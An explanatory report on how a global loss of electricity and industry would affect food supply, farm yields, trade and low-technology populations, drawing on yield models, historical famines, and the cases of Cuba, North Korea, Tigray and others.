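Healthy adults who have water can survive three days without food, and usually three weeks. The Irish hunger strikers who died in 1981 survived for 46 to 73 days. In the Minnesota starvation experiment of 1944–45, 36 young men lived for 24 weeks on about 1,570 kilocalories a day. They lost roughly a quarter of their weight and suffered badly, but none died. Babies, frail old people and many of the sick would be in danger much sooner. In a two-week blackout, thirst, infection and lack of medical care would probably kill more people than hunger.

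However, rationing can only share out food that arrives. Petermann and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that the authorities could distribute enough food throughout a blacked-out region, because nobody would have reliable information on stocks and needs. They also forecast fights over food and local unrest that the police can't always control. This is only their judgement, but it is hard to dismiss because Berlin had trouble delivering fuel when only part of the city had lost power.

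The Dutch famine of 1944–45 shows how much the food supply depends on transport. Farming areas in the east still had food, but after a railway strike the German occupiers blocked shipments to the western Netherlands, and canals later froze. Officials in the western cities kept issuing ration cards, but the daily ration fell below 1,000 kilocalories by the end of November and to about half that in February. People walked or cycled long distances to barter with farmers. About 20,000 of the roughly 4.5 million people in the affected area died. Most people survived, and there was no general disorder in the cities.

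In a regional blackout, rationing could prevent mass starvation if outside help restored deliveries within a few weeks. In a GCIL there would be no outside help. If grain were everyone's only food, the world's end-of-season stocks of roughly 900 million tonnes would last about six months at 600 grams per person a day. That assumes that countries share the grain perfectly, none of it spoils, and there is enough fuel to ship it across oceans. People far from the silos would run out much sooner, and everyone else would need another harvest before the stocks were gone.

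## Farming without fuel, fertiliser and electric pumps

In a GCIL, the size of the next harvest would depend on how well crops grow without the supplies farmers now buy. British farmers harvested about 2.5 tonnes of wheat per hectare in the 1940s and now harvest about 8. Better varieties explain part of the rise, and most of the rest comes from fertiliser, pesticides and machinery.

### What each input adds

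Machinery mainly saves time. A large tractor can plough 10 hectares or more in a day, while a pair of oxen can plough about 0.4. Speed also affects yield, because farmers have only a few weeks each to sow and harvest a crop. Tractors and combine harvesters run on diesel, which refineries cannot produce without electricity.

Plants need nitrogen to make protein. Air is mostly nitrogen, but most crops can't use it in that form. Legumes such as soybeans can, because bacteria in their roots convert it. Fertiliser factories convert it by the Haber–Bosch process, which combines nitrogen with hydrogen at over 400°C and more than 100 times atmospheric pressure to make ammonia. The hydrogen usually comes from natural gas, so a factory needs a working gas pipeline as well as electricity.

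At Rothamsted, an English research station, scientists have grown wheat on one strip of land without fertiliser or manure since 1843. It yields about 1 tonne per hectare, compared with 6 or more on well-fertilised strips in the same field. Crops have been drawing nutrients from that soil for 180 years, so farmers who suddenly lost fertiliser would get higher yields than this at first.

Manure, compost and legumes can replace some fertiliser without lowering yields. *Spatially differentiated nitrogen supply is key in a global food–fertilizer price crisis* estimates that this could cut fertiliser use by 49 per cent in Ethiopia and 44 per cent in Malawi, but only 11 per cent in India, where farmers use much more of it.

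Pesticides kill weeds, insects and fungi. Chemical factories make most pesticides from oil and gas. Without weedkillers, people have to hoe the fields, often several times a season.

Irrigation covers about a fifth of the world's cultivated land but supports 40 per cent of food production (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023, *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*). Without power, canals that run downhill from a river would keep working, but the wells with electric or diesel pumps that millions of Indian farmers rely on would stop.

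### A model built from a map of farms

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how far yields would fall if farmers everywhere lost these inputs. They studied maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which provide 57 per cent of the calories in the human diet. They divided the world into grid squares about 9 kilometres across at the equator and collected data for each square on each crop's yield around 2010, the use of nitrogen, pesticides and irrigation, and the climate and soil type. No worldwide map shows where farmers use tractors, so the researchers inferred this from a map of how farmers till the soil.

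They then used regression, a statistical method, to relate yields to inputs. The ordinary kind assumes that errors form a symmetrical bell curve. This suits yields badly, because they can't fall below zero and a few are very high. The researchers therefore used a gamma regression, which allows for the lopsided pattern, with a logarithmic link:

ln(μ) = β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 + …

Here μ is the expected yield, each x is an input or a feature of the climate or soil, and each β measures the strength of its effect. Taking the exponential of both sides gives:

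μ = e^β0 × e^(β1x1) × e^(β2x2) × …

Each input therefore multiplies the yield instead of adding a fixed number of tonnes. This is realistic in one respect, because fertiliser does less good in a field that is short of water. For wheat, reducing nitrogen from the highest use on the map to the lowest lowers the expected yield by 45 per cent, and doing the same for pesticides lowers it by 39 per cent. Making both reductions leaves 0.55 × 0.61, or about 34 per cent of the yield, whereas adding the two losses would leave 16 per cent. An average farm would lose less, because it starts well below the highest use.

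The researchers considered two phases. In the first year, powered irrigation stops but tractors run on stored fuel, and farmers have about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides. People slaughter most livestock for food but keep cattle to pull ploughs. From the second year on, these stocks are gone and the only added nitrogen comes from the cattle's manure. The researchers assumed one animal for every 5 hectares, each producing about 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year. That is about 8 kilograms per hectare, compared with the average of roughly 75 that farmers now spread in fertiliser alone.

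| Crop | Input with the largest effect | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years | Fit (McFadden's ρ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | Irrigation (40%) | 30% | 48% | 0.47 |
| Rice | Nitrogen (45%) | 32% | 35% | 0.40 |
| Soybeans | Machinery (36%) | 15% | 42% | 0.32 |
| Wheat | Nitrogen (45%) | 37% | 48% | 0.36 |

Soybeans do fairly well while the tractors still run, because they need no nitrogen fertiliser. Rice yields change little between the phases, probably because the crop has already lost most of its pumped water and fertiliser in the first year.

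Africa loses about 26 per cent averaged over both phases, with little difference between them, and Asia about 32 per cent. In Europe and South America, the loss grows from about 25 per cent in the first year to 44 per cent later. North America and Oceania lose the most, about 30 per cent in the first year and 48 per cent later. In some intensively farmed areas, including parts of Central Europe, the loss reaches 75 per cent.

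### How reliable the percentages are

The researchers fitted the model to 80 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. McFadden's ρ² measures how much better the model explains the data than a single average would, and values of 0.2 to 0.4 count as very good. The model's prediction that rice yields would rise by more than 10 per cent without pesticides is suspicious, and the researchers think it may come from mismatched maps.

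A good fit also doesn't show that the model can predict the effects of a sudden loss, because the data compare different places at one time rather than following each place through a change. A farmer in Iowa who ran out of fertiliser would lack the tools, seed and experience of a farmer in Malawi who already grows crops without it.

The model leaves out improved seed because no adequate worldwide data exist. Most maize in industrial countries grows from hybrid seed, which farmers buy every year because its offspring yield less. Moersdorf and colleagues therefore expect the real losses to be larger than their estimates. But farmers who use a lot of fertiliser also tend to use improved seed, so the regression's estimate of fertiliser's effect probably includes some of the gain from seed. If so, the estimated losses already include part of the loss from going without improved seed.

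Two other features of the method may exaggerate the fall in yields. The researchers compared predicted yields after the disaster with actual yields before it, and counted any increase as zero. Any model underestimates yields in some squares and overestimates them in others. The underestimates counted as losses and the overestimates could not offset them, so the method would find some loss even if no inputs had changed. Under the exponential formula, each extra kilogram of nitrogen also adds more to the yield than the last, but in field trials it usually adds less. The small amount of fertiliser left in the first year would probably raise yields more than the model predicts.

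An earlier review predicted that yields would return to pre-industrial levels, about 60 per cent below today's. *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) gives a fall of up to 40 per cent if trade and farm inputs fail. These two sources and the Moersdorf study aren't independent, because all three involve David Denkenberger of ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after catastrophes.

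A separate group at Aalto University in Finland used machine learning to estimate how cuts in farm inputs affect crop yields. *Data for article Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields* (Ahvo, 2023) describes cuts of 25, 50 and 75 per cent in all inputs, as well as a scenario with none. A 50 per cent cut reduced world maize production by up to 26 per cent and wheat by up to 21 per cent. Ahvo found that fertiliser mattered most and that the highest-yielding regions lost the most, while low-yielding ones seldom suffered.

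Taken together, these estimates make a 35 to 60 per cent fall in yield per hectare plausible from the second year on. The total harvest would fall further if farmers also planted less land.

### Diesel, oxen and hoes

Moersdorf and colleagues calculate that stored diesel could power the world's farms for a year. They put stocks at the equivalent of 147 million tonnes of oil and annual farm demand at 111 million, so farms would need three-quarters of all the diesel. They would leave petrol for essential transport, but most lorries run on diesel, as do the generators at hospitals and waterworks. The fuel would also have to reach the farms before the sowing season ended.

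After that, farmers would need working animals. If each animal worked 5 hectares, the world's cropland of about 1.5 billion hectares would need 300 million cattle, about a fifth of the present herd. The main problem would be training, because almost no cattle in North America or Europe have ever worn a yoke and few farmers there know how to train them.

At 5 hectares per animal, a pair of oxen has to plough 10 hectares. An experienced pair ploughing 0.4 hectares a day would finish in 25 days, which is feasible, but a half-trained pair that managed only 0.2 would take 50, longer than many sowing seasons. A young ox can learn basic commands within weeks, but it usually takes a year or more to build the strength and steadiness for full days of work. Farmers would have to start training during the first year, while their tractors still ran, and workshops would have to make millions of yokes and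 ploughs.

Working animals also need feed. Around 1920, American farms had about 25 million horses and mules, and growing their feed took roughly a quarter of the country's cropland. In the model, draft cattle live on straw and rough forage, which leaves all the grain for people. Oxen can do light work on that diet, but they usually need richer feed during heavy ploughing.

People without draught animals can dig by hand, but one person takes about 50 days to turn over a hectare with a hoe or spade. A worker with 30 days to prepare the ground could manage 0.6 hectares. At about half of today's average wheat yield, that land would produce roughly 1.1 tonnes, enough to feed five people for a year, or about four after seed and storage losses. At least a quarter of the population would have to work in the fields at sowing time. In the United States, fewer than 2 per cent of workers now farm.

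The harvest then has to reach the cities. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport continues, and Cuba's current fuel shortage suggests how limited it might be. A US oil blockade has greatly worsened an existing energy crisis there this year. AFP's *Del tractor al buey* (2026) reports power cuts of up to 70 hours and diesel at more than $3 a litre, about half the average monthly wage in the public sector. Tractors stand idle and farmers are ploughing with oxen again. Some farmers can no longer irrigate or make deliveries and are trying to sell their land, according to 14ymedio's *Los guajiros cubanos intentan vender tierras a precio de remate* (2026).

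Food is still transported in Cuba, but in smaller quantities and at a much higher price. *Cuba's Food System Faces Collapse* (Hernandez, 2026) describes horse-drawn carts and adapted bicycles replacing the normal distribution network. An ear of maize that costs 30 pesos at the farm sells for 200 to 250 in Havana, a difference that *Widespread Hunger in Cuba* (Gomez, 2026) attributes to transport. Acento's *Agricultores cubanos se apresuran a vender sus tierras* reports that crops have rotted in the fields. US financial sanctions and years of economic decline have also contributed to the hunger, but a country with no new fuel at all would probably manage no better.

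### A calorie budget

Emily Cassidy and colleagues at the University of Minnesota calculated in 2013 that only 55 per cent of the world's crop calories went directly to people, while 36 per cent went to animal feed and 9 per cent to biofuel and other industrial uses. Biofuel's share has probably grown since.

The budget below starts with rounded recent harvests of 1,200 million tonnes of maize, 800 million of wheat, 530 million of milled rice and 400 million of soybeans, and applies these shares and the modelled falls to them. It counts 3.5 million kilocalories per tonne of grain and 4 million per tonne of soybeans, and divides the total among 8.3 billion people. It reduces a rough estimate for other crops in the same proportion as the four main ones. It deducts a quarter of what is left for people to cover seed and losses in storage, transport and kitchens.

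| Kilocalories per person per day | Today | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize, wheat, rice and soybeans | 3,450 | 2,420 | 1,910 |
| Other crops | 1,750 | 1,230 | 970 |
| Total harvest | 5,200 | 3,650 | 2,880 |
| Fed to animals | 1,870 | 0 | 0 |
| Biofuel and industry | 470 | 0 | 0 |
| Left for people | 2,860 | 3,650 | 2,880 |
| Seed and losses | 720 | 910 | 720 |
| Available to eat | 2,140 | 2,740 | 2,160 |

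Today people also get several hundred kilocalories a day from meat, milk, eggs and fish. Some of this would remain, because cattle and sheep can live on grass.

The harvest falls by about 45 per cent in the later years, almost exactly the share that now goes to animals and industry. If people ate all of the remaining harvest, the world could on paper feed everyone, with 2,160 kilocalories each a day, just above the 2,100 that humanitarian agencies plan on.

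But the margin is only 3 per cent, much smaller than the uncertainty in the yields. If yields fell by 60 per cent, the ration would be about 1,560 kilocalories. It would be about the same if yields fell as modelled and farmers also planted a little over a quarter less land. With the modelled fall alone, feeding a tenth of the harvest to animals would cut the ration to about 1,940. Storage losses could also exceed the allowance, because many farms in wet climates use gas and electric fans to dry their grain, which goes mouldy if it stays damp.

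The world average also does not show where the food is. The United States grows roughly 400 million tonnes of maize a year, and half of that would contain more than twice the calories all Americans need in a year. Japan produces less than 40 per cent of its food calories. It would produce less without fertiliser and fuel, and would need ships to bring it American maize.

Food has to be available at the right time as well as in the right place. If the power failed just after sowing, people would have to live on stocks until the harvest, and in cities these would run out within weeks unless deliveries resumed. People could starve in those months even if the average food supply over the year were sufficient.

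### What would happen to trade

In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) applied the yield losses for the later years to trade between countries in 2022. They assumed that each of a country's exports falls by the same percentage as its yield, and that no country finds new trading partners.

They conclude that most countries would lose 25 to 50 per cent of their food imports. Their detailed results show somewhat smaller losses for some crops. Most countries would lose 20 to 30 per cent of their wheat and rice imports and 20 to 40 per cent of their soybean imports, although some in Africa and Europe would lose 40 to 60 per cent of their wheat. China, Turkey, Indonesia and Egypt would lose the largest amounts of wheat. Russian production would fall less than that of Central Europe or the United States because Russian farmers use less fertiliser.

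The researchers describe these losses as a minimum, because they left out export bans and the loss of transport. To see how much bans could matter, suppose a country harvests 100 million tonnes of grain, uses 80 million and exports 20 million. If the harvest falls by 45 per cent, to 55 million tonnes, in the model the country still exports 11 million. But even with no exports, it would be 25 million tonnes short of its normal use. Its government would probably ban exports, as India did with wheat in 2022 after a much smaller fall in the harvest.

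Exporting countries could still have grain to spare if they stopped feeding it to animals. Importing countries would therefore depend on foreign farmers slaughtering their herds quickly and foreign governments allowing grain exports.

Ships need fuel and ports need power, so even willing exporters might be unable to deliver. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that most world trade would stop for lack of transport. This assumption fits a GCIL better than the trade model does. Such a halt would leave countries such as Egypt and Japan with little food beyond their own harvests and stocks.

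### Cuba and North Korea in the 1990s

No country has lost all its farm inputs at once, but Cuba and North Korea came fairly close. Both farmed with tractors, large amounts of fertiliser and powered irrigation, and both relied on cheap Soviet oil. The supply shrank rapidly as the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

| | Cuba | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Fertiliser imports fell by about 77 per cent and pesticide imports by about 60 per cent | Most Soviet oil stopped; fertiliser use fell by well over half |
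| Cropland per person | About 0.3 hectares | Less than 0.1 hectares |
| Harvest | Sugar output fell from about 8 million tonnes in 1990 to just over 4 million in 1993 | Grain output fell by about half by 1996, though the earlier figures are doubtful |
| Hunger | Widespread weight loss, but no mass starvation | Famine, with estimates from 240,000 to 1 million deaths |

In Cuba, average food intake fell from about 2,900 kilocalories a day to about 1,860 in 1993. Adults lost roughly 5 kilograms on average. More than 50,000 people developed nerve damage, often affecting their sight, which doctors linked mainly to poor diet. Farmers brought back oxen, and the number of working animals more than doubled during the decade. The government split large state farms into cooperatives, encouraged vegetable plots in cities and legalised farmers' markets in 1994. It also kept the ration system and opened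 public canteens. *El hambre en Cuba alcanza niveles preocupantes* (Pradas, 2026) notes that these canteens still exist.

Cuba never stopped importing food, although some writers have presented it as proof that a country can feed itself without industrial inputs. It could pay for those imports with sugar, tourism and money from relatives abroad, and it now imports about 80 per cent of what it eats. BBC Mundo's *Por qué Cuba no produce suficiente comida* blames the low domestic production on US sanctions, failed state planning and a long dependence on sugar.

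North Korea started from a worse position than Cuba, with twice as many people, less cropland, and cold winters that allow only a short growing season. Its irrigation depended on electric pumps, and its own fertiliser factories slowed as fuel and electricity ran short. Farmers had relied on heavy doses of fertiliser to get high yields from poor soil, so they lost more when the supply stopped. Floods in 1995 and 1996 then destroyed crops and grain stores.

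North Korea's grain harvest fell by about as much as Moersdorf and colleagues predict for the worst-affected continents. This shows that losing inputs on this scale can halve a harvest within a few years. It doesn't confirm their model, because floods caused part of the drop and nobody knows exactly how much the country had grown before.

Government decisions also affected how many people died. North Korea's leaders spent scarce money on the army, restricted travel and private trade, and did not appeal widely for foreign aid until 1995. Rations stopped later in Pyongyang, the capital, than in the industrial cities of the northeast, where many factory workers had no land of their own. Some families survived by trading illegally, gathering wild plants or crossing into China.

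Both countries had advantages that nobody would have in a GCIL. Their electricity was unreliable but never stopped completely, and ships could still bring food from abroad. North Korea received millions of tonnes of food aid from 1995, much of it from China, South Korea and the United States, where farmers still had diesel and fertiliser.

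## How low-technology populations live and what they would lose

Farmers who already use little fertiliser, diesel or pesticide would lose the smallest share of their harvest in a global catastrophic infrastructure loss (GCIL). But Jehn and colleagues point out that countries that farm this way usually have low yields already. Many of their people also rely on trade and aid for things they can't grow or make.

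### Who counts as low-technology

Low-technology populations get most of their food, water and fuel locally, without grid electricity or digital systems. People use the term for groups that have little else in common.

The smallest low-technology populations are the peoples who avoid contact with outsiders. Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous rights, counts at least 196 such peoples or groups in 10 countries in *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025). Of these, 188 live in South America, six in Asia and two in the Pacific, according to Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025). The largest, the Mashco Piro of Peru, has roughly 750 members, so the total would be under 150,000 people even if every group were that large. They know that outsiders exist and choose to stay away, often because earlier contact brought killings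 or epidemics.

Other hunter-gatherers trade with their neighbours and often work for them. EBSCO's *Hunting and Gathering Societies* cites a 2003 estimate that about 1.3 million people lived in such communities, but only 170,000 to 218,000 of them still lived mainly by hunting and gathering. The number is probably lower now.

Herders are far more numerous. About 500 million people rely on pastoralism, according to the UNCCD, the United Nations convention on desertification. Nobody has a reliable count of subsistence farmers. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) counts 579 million farms in the world, of which about 490 million (85 per cent) are smaller than 2 hectares. But many of these small farms sell most of what they grow, and some have tractors and electric pumps.

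The World Bank (2026) reports that 655 million people have no electricity, more than 560 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The ITU (2026), the UN agency for telecommunications, estimates that 2 billion people do not use the internet.

The Amish, a Christian community in North America, limit technology by choice. They numbered about 421,200 in June 2026, and their population doubles roughly every 20 years, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*.

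These groups overlap, so adding their numbers together would count many people several times. A family in rural Niger may keep goats, farm 1 hectare and have neither electricity nor the internet. SEforALL (2026), which promotes access to energy, notes that the remaining gaps in electricity supply are mostly in Africa and in rural communities, where many small farmers live. But being offline is a poor indicator of how someone gets food and water. Even if everyone without electricity were also offline, more than 1.3 billion offline people would still have electricity, and many of them live in towns.

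The groups also want different things. Wamaxuá Awá, a Brazilian who lived in the forest until 2009, told Survival International that he would advise uncontacted Awá to stay there. Many farmers without electricity want it. Although 89 million people gained access in 2024, the population grew so fast that the number without electricity fell by only 11.5 million.

### What comes from outside

Almost every group gets something from the industrial economy.

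| Group | Mostly local | From outside |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated peoples | Food, water, shelter, plant medicines | Metal, through trade, raids or salvage |
| Other hunter-gatherers | Game, fish, wild plants | Grain, tools, salt, cloth, medicines, wages |
| Herders | Milk, meat, pack animals | Grain, salt, sugar, medicines for people and animals, phones, food aid in droughts |
| Small farmers | Staple crops, firewood, well water | Fertiliser, some seed, tools, salt, cooking oil, medicines, vaccines, phones, mobile money, remittances, imported grain, food aid |
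| Amish | Horses, timber, some food | Diesel, propane, steel, hospital care, factory wages, customers |

Herders depend on trade because grain is a much cheaper source of calories than meat. Suppose a goat yields 10 kilograms of meat, or about 17,000 kilocalories, and sells for 60 kilograms of maize. The maize contains about 210,000 kilocalories, about 12 times as much as the meat. A herding family that trades can therefore live on a much smaller herd than it would need if it lived only on the meat and milk of its own animals.

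The economist Amartya Sen showed how herders' trade of animals for grain failed in the Ethiopian famine of the early 1970s. Drought killed many animals, and the price of the survivors fell sharply against the price of grain. Herders starved partly because they could no longer buy enough food with the animals they had left. If lorries stopped bringing grain to herding areas, herders could starve in the same way without a drought.

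The Amish are also tied to the wider economy. In some communities, fewer than 10 per cent of households live mainly from farming, according to Elizabethtown College's *Occupations*. Many Amish men in northern Indiana work in factories that assemble recreational vehicles, and most Amish farmers milk by machine and cool the milk in large tanks. Valentini's *The Amish Way* describes diesel engines, propane refrigerators and a growing use of solar power in Amish communities in Ohio. Amish farmers have trained draught horses and know how to work them, which would be a great advantage once the diesel ran out. But the Amish would lose their wages and most of their customers, and their non-Amish neighbours would be hungry.

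### How much food Ethiopian farmers buy

Sibhatu and Qaim (2017), in *Rural food security, subsistence agriculture, and seasonality*, analysed government survey data on 10,322 households in rural Ethiopia, collected every month from July 2010 to June 2011. On average, the households grew 58 per cent of their calories and depended on markets for the other 42 per cent. The home-grown share rose to 65 per cent in December, after the main harvest, and fell to 44 per cent in June, when stocks were running low.

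The households consumed an average of 2,559 kilocalories per person per day. Without the food they bought, they would have had about 1,480, slightly less than the men in the Minnesota starvation experiment received. In June they would have had about 1,100.

These figures overstate how badly the households would fare. Farmers could eat some of the crops they now sell, and much of the food in a village market comes from nearby farms, so some trade could continue without electricity or diesel. But the households used money from outside farming to pay for about half of the food they bought, or 22 per cent of all their calories. That money came from wages, handicrafts, small businesses and relatives, and families relied on it most just before the harvest.

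The poorest households depended most on markets. Severely undernourished households grew a smaller share of their own calories than well-fed ones, probably because they had less land. Households bought all of their cooking oil, sugar and spices, and markets provided more than 80 per cent of the variety in their diet.

Farmers elsewhere in Africa often buy even more. *Local and regional food production diversity are positively associated with household dietary diversity* (Nguyen and Qaim, 2025) uses almost 90,000 household observations from six countries. Rural households grew 33 per cent of their food by value, bought 59 per cent and got the rest from other sources such as gifts. The home-grown share ranged from 19 per cent in Niger to 43 per cent in Ethiopia. Shares by value make farmers look more dependent on bought food than shares by calories do, because purchases such as oil and meat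 tend to cost more per calorie than home-grown grain.

Rural Tanzanians also bought a larger share of the food they ate at home in 2019 (67.5 per cent) than in 2008 (54 per cent), according to *Dietary inadequacy in Tanzania is linked to the rising cost of nutritious foods*. *Affordability of nutritious foods for complementary feeding in Eastern and Southern Africa* reports that rural households in Mozambique are an exception in the region, buying only about 30 per cent of their food.

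*Pollinator-dependent crops significantly contribute to diets and reduce household nutrient deficiencies* gives very different estimates, but its figures are inconsistent. A table puts the home-grown share of calories at 90 per cent in Ethiopia and about 80 per cent in Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania, while the text gives 86 per cent for Ethiopia and more than 90 per cent for the other three. The lower estimates therefore deserve more weight.

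### Evidence that they would cope

Islands cut off by storms provide some of the best evidence. Cyclone Zoe struck Tikopia, a remote island in the Solomon Islands with more than 1,000 inhabitants, at the end of December 2002. Everyone survived, some by sheltering under overhanging rocks, but the outside world heard nothing for days and feared that many people had died. The islanders traditionally store fermented breadfruit and other starchy food in pits in case of storms. But the cyclone had wrecked most of their gardens, and they needed food from relief ships while new crops grew.

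The Sentinelese, who live on an Indian island and reject all contact, were among the first people in the path of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. The crew of a coastguard helicopter flew over two days later and saw no sign that the wave had harmed them, according to Survival International. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many Sentinelese there were before or after the tsunami.

Border closures during the COVID-19 pandemic were a milder test that affected many more communities. Caroline Ferguson and colleagues studied 199 coastal villages in seven Pacific island countries in 2020. Villages that grew and caught most of their own food, and shared it, generally managed well, while those that relied more on imports had more difficulty. Vanuatu had closed its borders to keep the virus out when Cyclone Harold hit that April. The government did not let foreign relief workers in, so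 local organisations ran most of the response. However, cargo ships kept arriving in all these cases.

People with gardens, fishing grounds and wells can survive for weeks or months without help, and most don't need electricity to do it. Farms of under 2 hectares grow nearly 60 per cent of the food in low- and lower-middle-income countries, according to the FAO. Many of these farms already use oxen, and people there know how to plant, store and cook food without machines.

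Low population density would help some groups by slowing the spread of disease. Measles, for example, dies out in an isolated population of fewer than a few hundred thousand people because it runs out of new people to infect. But many small farmers live in crowded countryside. Rwanda has more than 500 people per square kilometre, about twice as many as Germany.

### What could go wrong

Many of these communities have little food to spare. Small farmers and their families make up a disproportionate share of the 2.3 billion people who lack reliable access to enough food, according to FAO's *The State of Food and Agriculture 2025*. In rural Ethiopia, 12 per cent of households consumed less than 1,500 kilocalories per person per day in a year when trade was normal.

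A bad harvest can turn this into famine if no food arrives from elsewhere. Drought and civil war in Ethiopia killed at least 400,000 people in 1983–85. When another severe drought struck in 2015–16, the government and foreign donors fed more than 10 million people, and there was no famine on that scale. Much of the grain came by ship to Djibouti and then by lorry. In a GCIL, Ethiopia would probably have no imported grain during a drought.

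Medicines would be harder to replace than food. More than 20 million people in eastern and southern Africa have HIV, and most take daily drugs made in factories, many of which are in India. Without treatment, the virus would make many of them ill within months and kill most within several years. The World Health Organization and its partners estimated in 2024 that vaccines had saved 154 million lives over 50 years, mainly among small children. If vaccine supplies stopped, people already vaccinated would keep much of their protection, but children born afterwards would have none of their own.

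The US government's cuts to foreign aid in 2025 give an idea of how many lives depend on it. A *Lancet* study that year projected more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if the cuts continued. The estimate comes from a model that assumes other donors and recipient countries do not fill the gap, which they would be unable to do in a GCIL.

The war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, came closest to testing what happens when a farming region loses its links to the outside. Most of Tigray's roughly 6 million people farmed, ploughing with oxen. For much of the war, from November 2020 to November 2022, they had no electricity, phones or banks, and the government let in little fuel, fertiliser or aid. By August 2022, the World Food Programme estimated that 89 per cent of the population lacked reliable access to enough food and that almost half were severely short. Hospitals ran out of insulin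 and other basic drugs. Very uncertain estimates put civilian deaths from violence, hunger and lack of medical care in the hundreds of thousands.

Soldiers contributed to this by looting grain, killing or stealing oxen and stopping people from farming, so isolation was not the only cause. The case is therefore better evidence about war than about life without electricity, and it suggests that armed groups could be a greater danger to farmers than the loss of the grid.

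Hungry people leaving the cities are another possible danger. In the countries that Nguyen and Qaim studied, the average rural household lives about 31 kilometres from the nearest urban centre, which a healthy adult can walk in a day. When India imposed a lockdown in March 2020, more than 10 million migrant workers went home, many on foot. They mostly joined relatives, and there was no wave of raids on villages. But their families had to feed them just as they stopped sending money home. The government was also giving free grain to about 800 million people, so the returning workers were much less desperate than people would be in a country with no rations.

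Even friendly strangers are dangerous to isolated peoples because they can bring disease. Survival International reports that disease typically kills more than 80 per cent of newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon. That figure comes from a campaign group, but doctors and anthropologists have recorded several peoples losing half or more of their members within a few years of contact. The greatest current threats to these groups are loggers, miners and ranchers. If a collapse stopped their work, some groups might be safer than they are today, unless hungry people moved into the forests.

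### How small groups can lose skills

Many skills survive only because enough people practise them. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a mathematical explanation for why Aboriginal Tasmanians had a simpler set of tools than people on the Australian mainland. Rising seas cut Tasmania off more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools in older sites there but hardly any from the last 3,000 years or so, and the islanders stopped eating most kinds of fish.

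In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in a group of N people. Most do worse than their teacher, but a few do better by luck or insight, and the best of them becomes the teacher of the next generation. The average skill z changes in each generation by:

Δz = −α + β(ln N + 0.577)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the teacher's skill, and β measures how much the copies vary. The logarithm appears because a larger group is more likely to include an exceptional learner, although each extra person adds less to that chance than the one before. Skill holds steady when the right-hand side is zero, which gives a critical group size:

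N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The group needs about 620 people to keep the skill if α is 7 times β, and about 1,670 if the skill is harder to copy and α is 8 times β. A small group can therefore keep simple skills while gradually losing difficult ones. N includes everyone who can learn from the same teacher, so regular contact between bands increases N.

Critics object to both the model and the Tasmanian evidence. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the number and complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depend mainly on their environment, and that the Tasmanians had the tools they needed. Giving up fish may have been sensible where people could get fattier food, such as seals. Krist Vaesen and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that children in many societies learn mainly from their parents, whereas Henrich's result requires learners to find and copy the most skilled person in the whole group. They also found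 no consistent link between population size and complexity in the archaeological record.

Other evidence supports Henrich. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that larger Pacific island populations had more kinds of fishing gear, though they compared only ten societies. In a computer game devised by Maxime Derex and colleagues in 2013, larger groups of players were better at preserving a complicated design. Population size probably matters for difficult skills, but no one can say how many people a particular skill requires.

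Tasmania is also a poor example of a society dying out through isolation. Its people lived there for thousands of years after the sea cut them off, until British colonists killed or removed most of them in the nineteenth century. Their descendants still live there, and about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census.

The sudden death of experts can destroy a skill much faster. In the early nineteenth century, an epidemic killed many older members of the Inughuit, a small Inuit group in northwest Greenland. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or the bows they had used to hunt caribou. They went without both for decades, until migrants from Baffin Island retaught them the skills in the 1860s. The Inughuit case is a better guide than Tasmania to what might happen in the first years after a catastrophe, because those years would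 bring disease and hunger, which kill old people first.

Africa's farming populations are far too large for Henrich's effect to threaten their basic skills. They are vulnerable instead because cheap factory goods have replaced some local crafts. Smiths in many parts of Africa once smelted iron from ore, but imported metal had ended most of this work by the mid-twentieth century. Smiths still make hoes and knives from scrap, and a country with many cars that no longer ran would have enough scrap for decades.

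### Countries that went straight to mobile phones

Many African countries never built large landline networks or many rural bank branches, and people there now use mobile phones to talk, save and send money. The lack of landlines makes them only slightly less resilient, because landlines need power too. Operators in countries with unreliable grids also tend to fit masts with solar panels, large batteries or diesel generators, so a village mast in Kenya may keep working longer in a power cut than one in Germany.

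Mobile money is a more serious weakness because families now use it to cope with bad luck. In a 2014 study of M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for sending money by text message, William Jack and Tavneet Suri reported that households without it cut their consumption by about 7 per cent after an illness, crop failure or similar setback. Households with it hardly cut theirs, because relatives and friends sent money from a distance. If the service stopped, those families would lose this protection just when everyone had suffered a setback.

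In February 2024, during Sudan's civil war, phone networks failed across most of the country. Volunteers in Khartoum had to close many of their communal kitchens because donors could no longer send money through a banking app. Some people regained a connection by paying to use smuggled Starlink dishes. Tonga had a similar problem in January 2022, when a volcanic eruption broke its only undersea cable to the outside world. Tongans rely heavily on money from relatives abroad, and at first many could not receive it. A repair ship restored the cable after about five weeks.

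Poor countries as a whole still depend less on phones than rich ones do. Only 57 per cent of people aged 10 or over in low-income countries own a mobile phone, and 32 per cent of the population use the internet, according to the ITU. Most rural markets still use cash, so traders there could carry on much as usual in a digital outage, although city workers would have no easy way to send money home.

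Somalia is an exception. A World Bank survey found in 2017 that about 70 per cent of adults used mobile money, mostly in US dollars. The central bank had not issued new notes since 1991, and the International Monetary Fund estimated that about 98 per cent of the local currency in circulation was counterfeit. If the phones stopped working, Somalis would have to trade with whatever dollar notes they had, or with credit, livestock and grain.

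## Deaths, extinction and the chance of rebuilding

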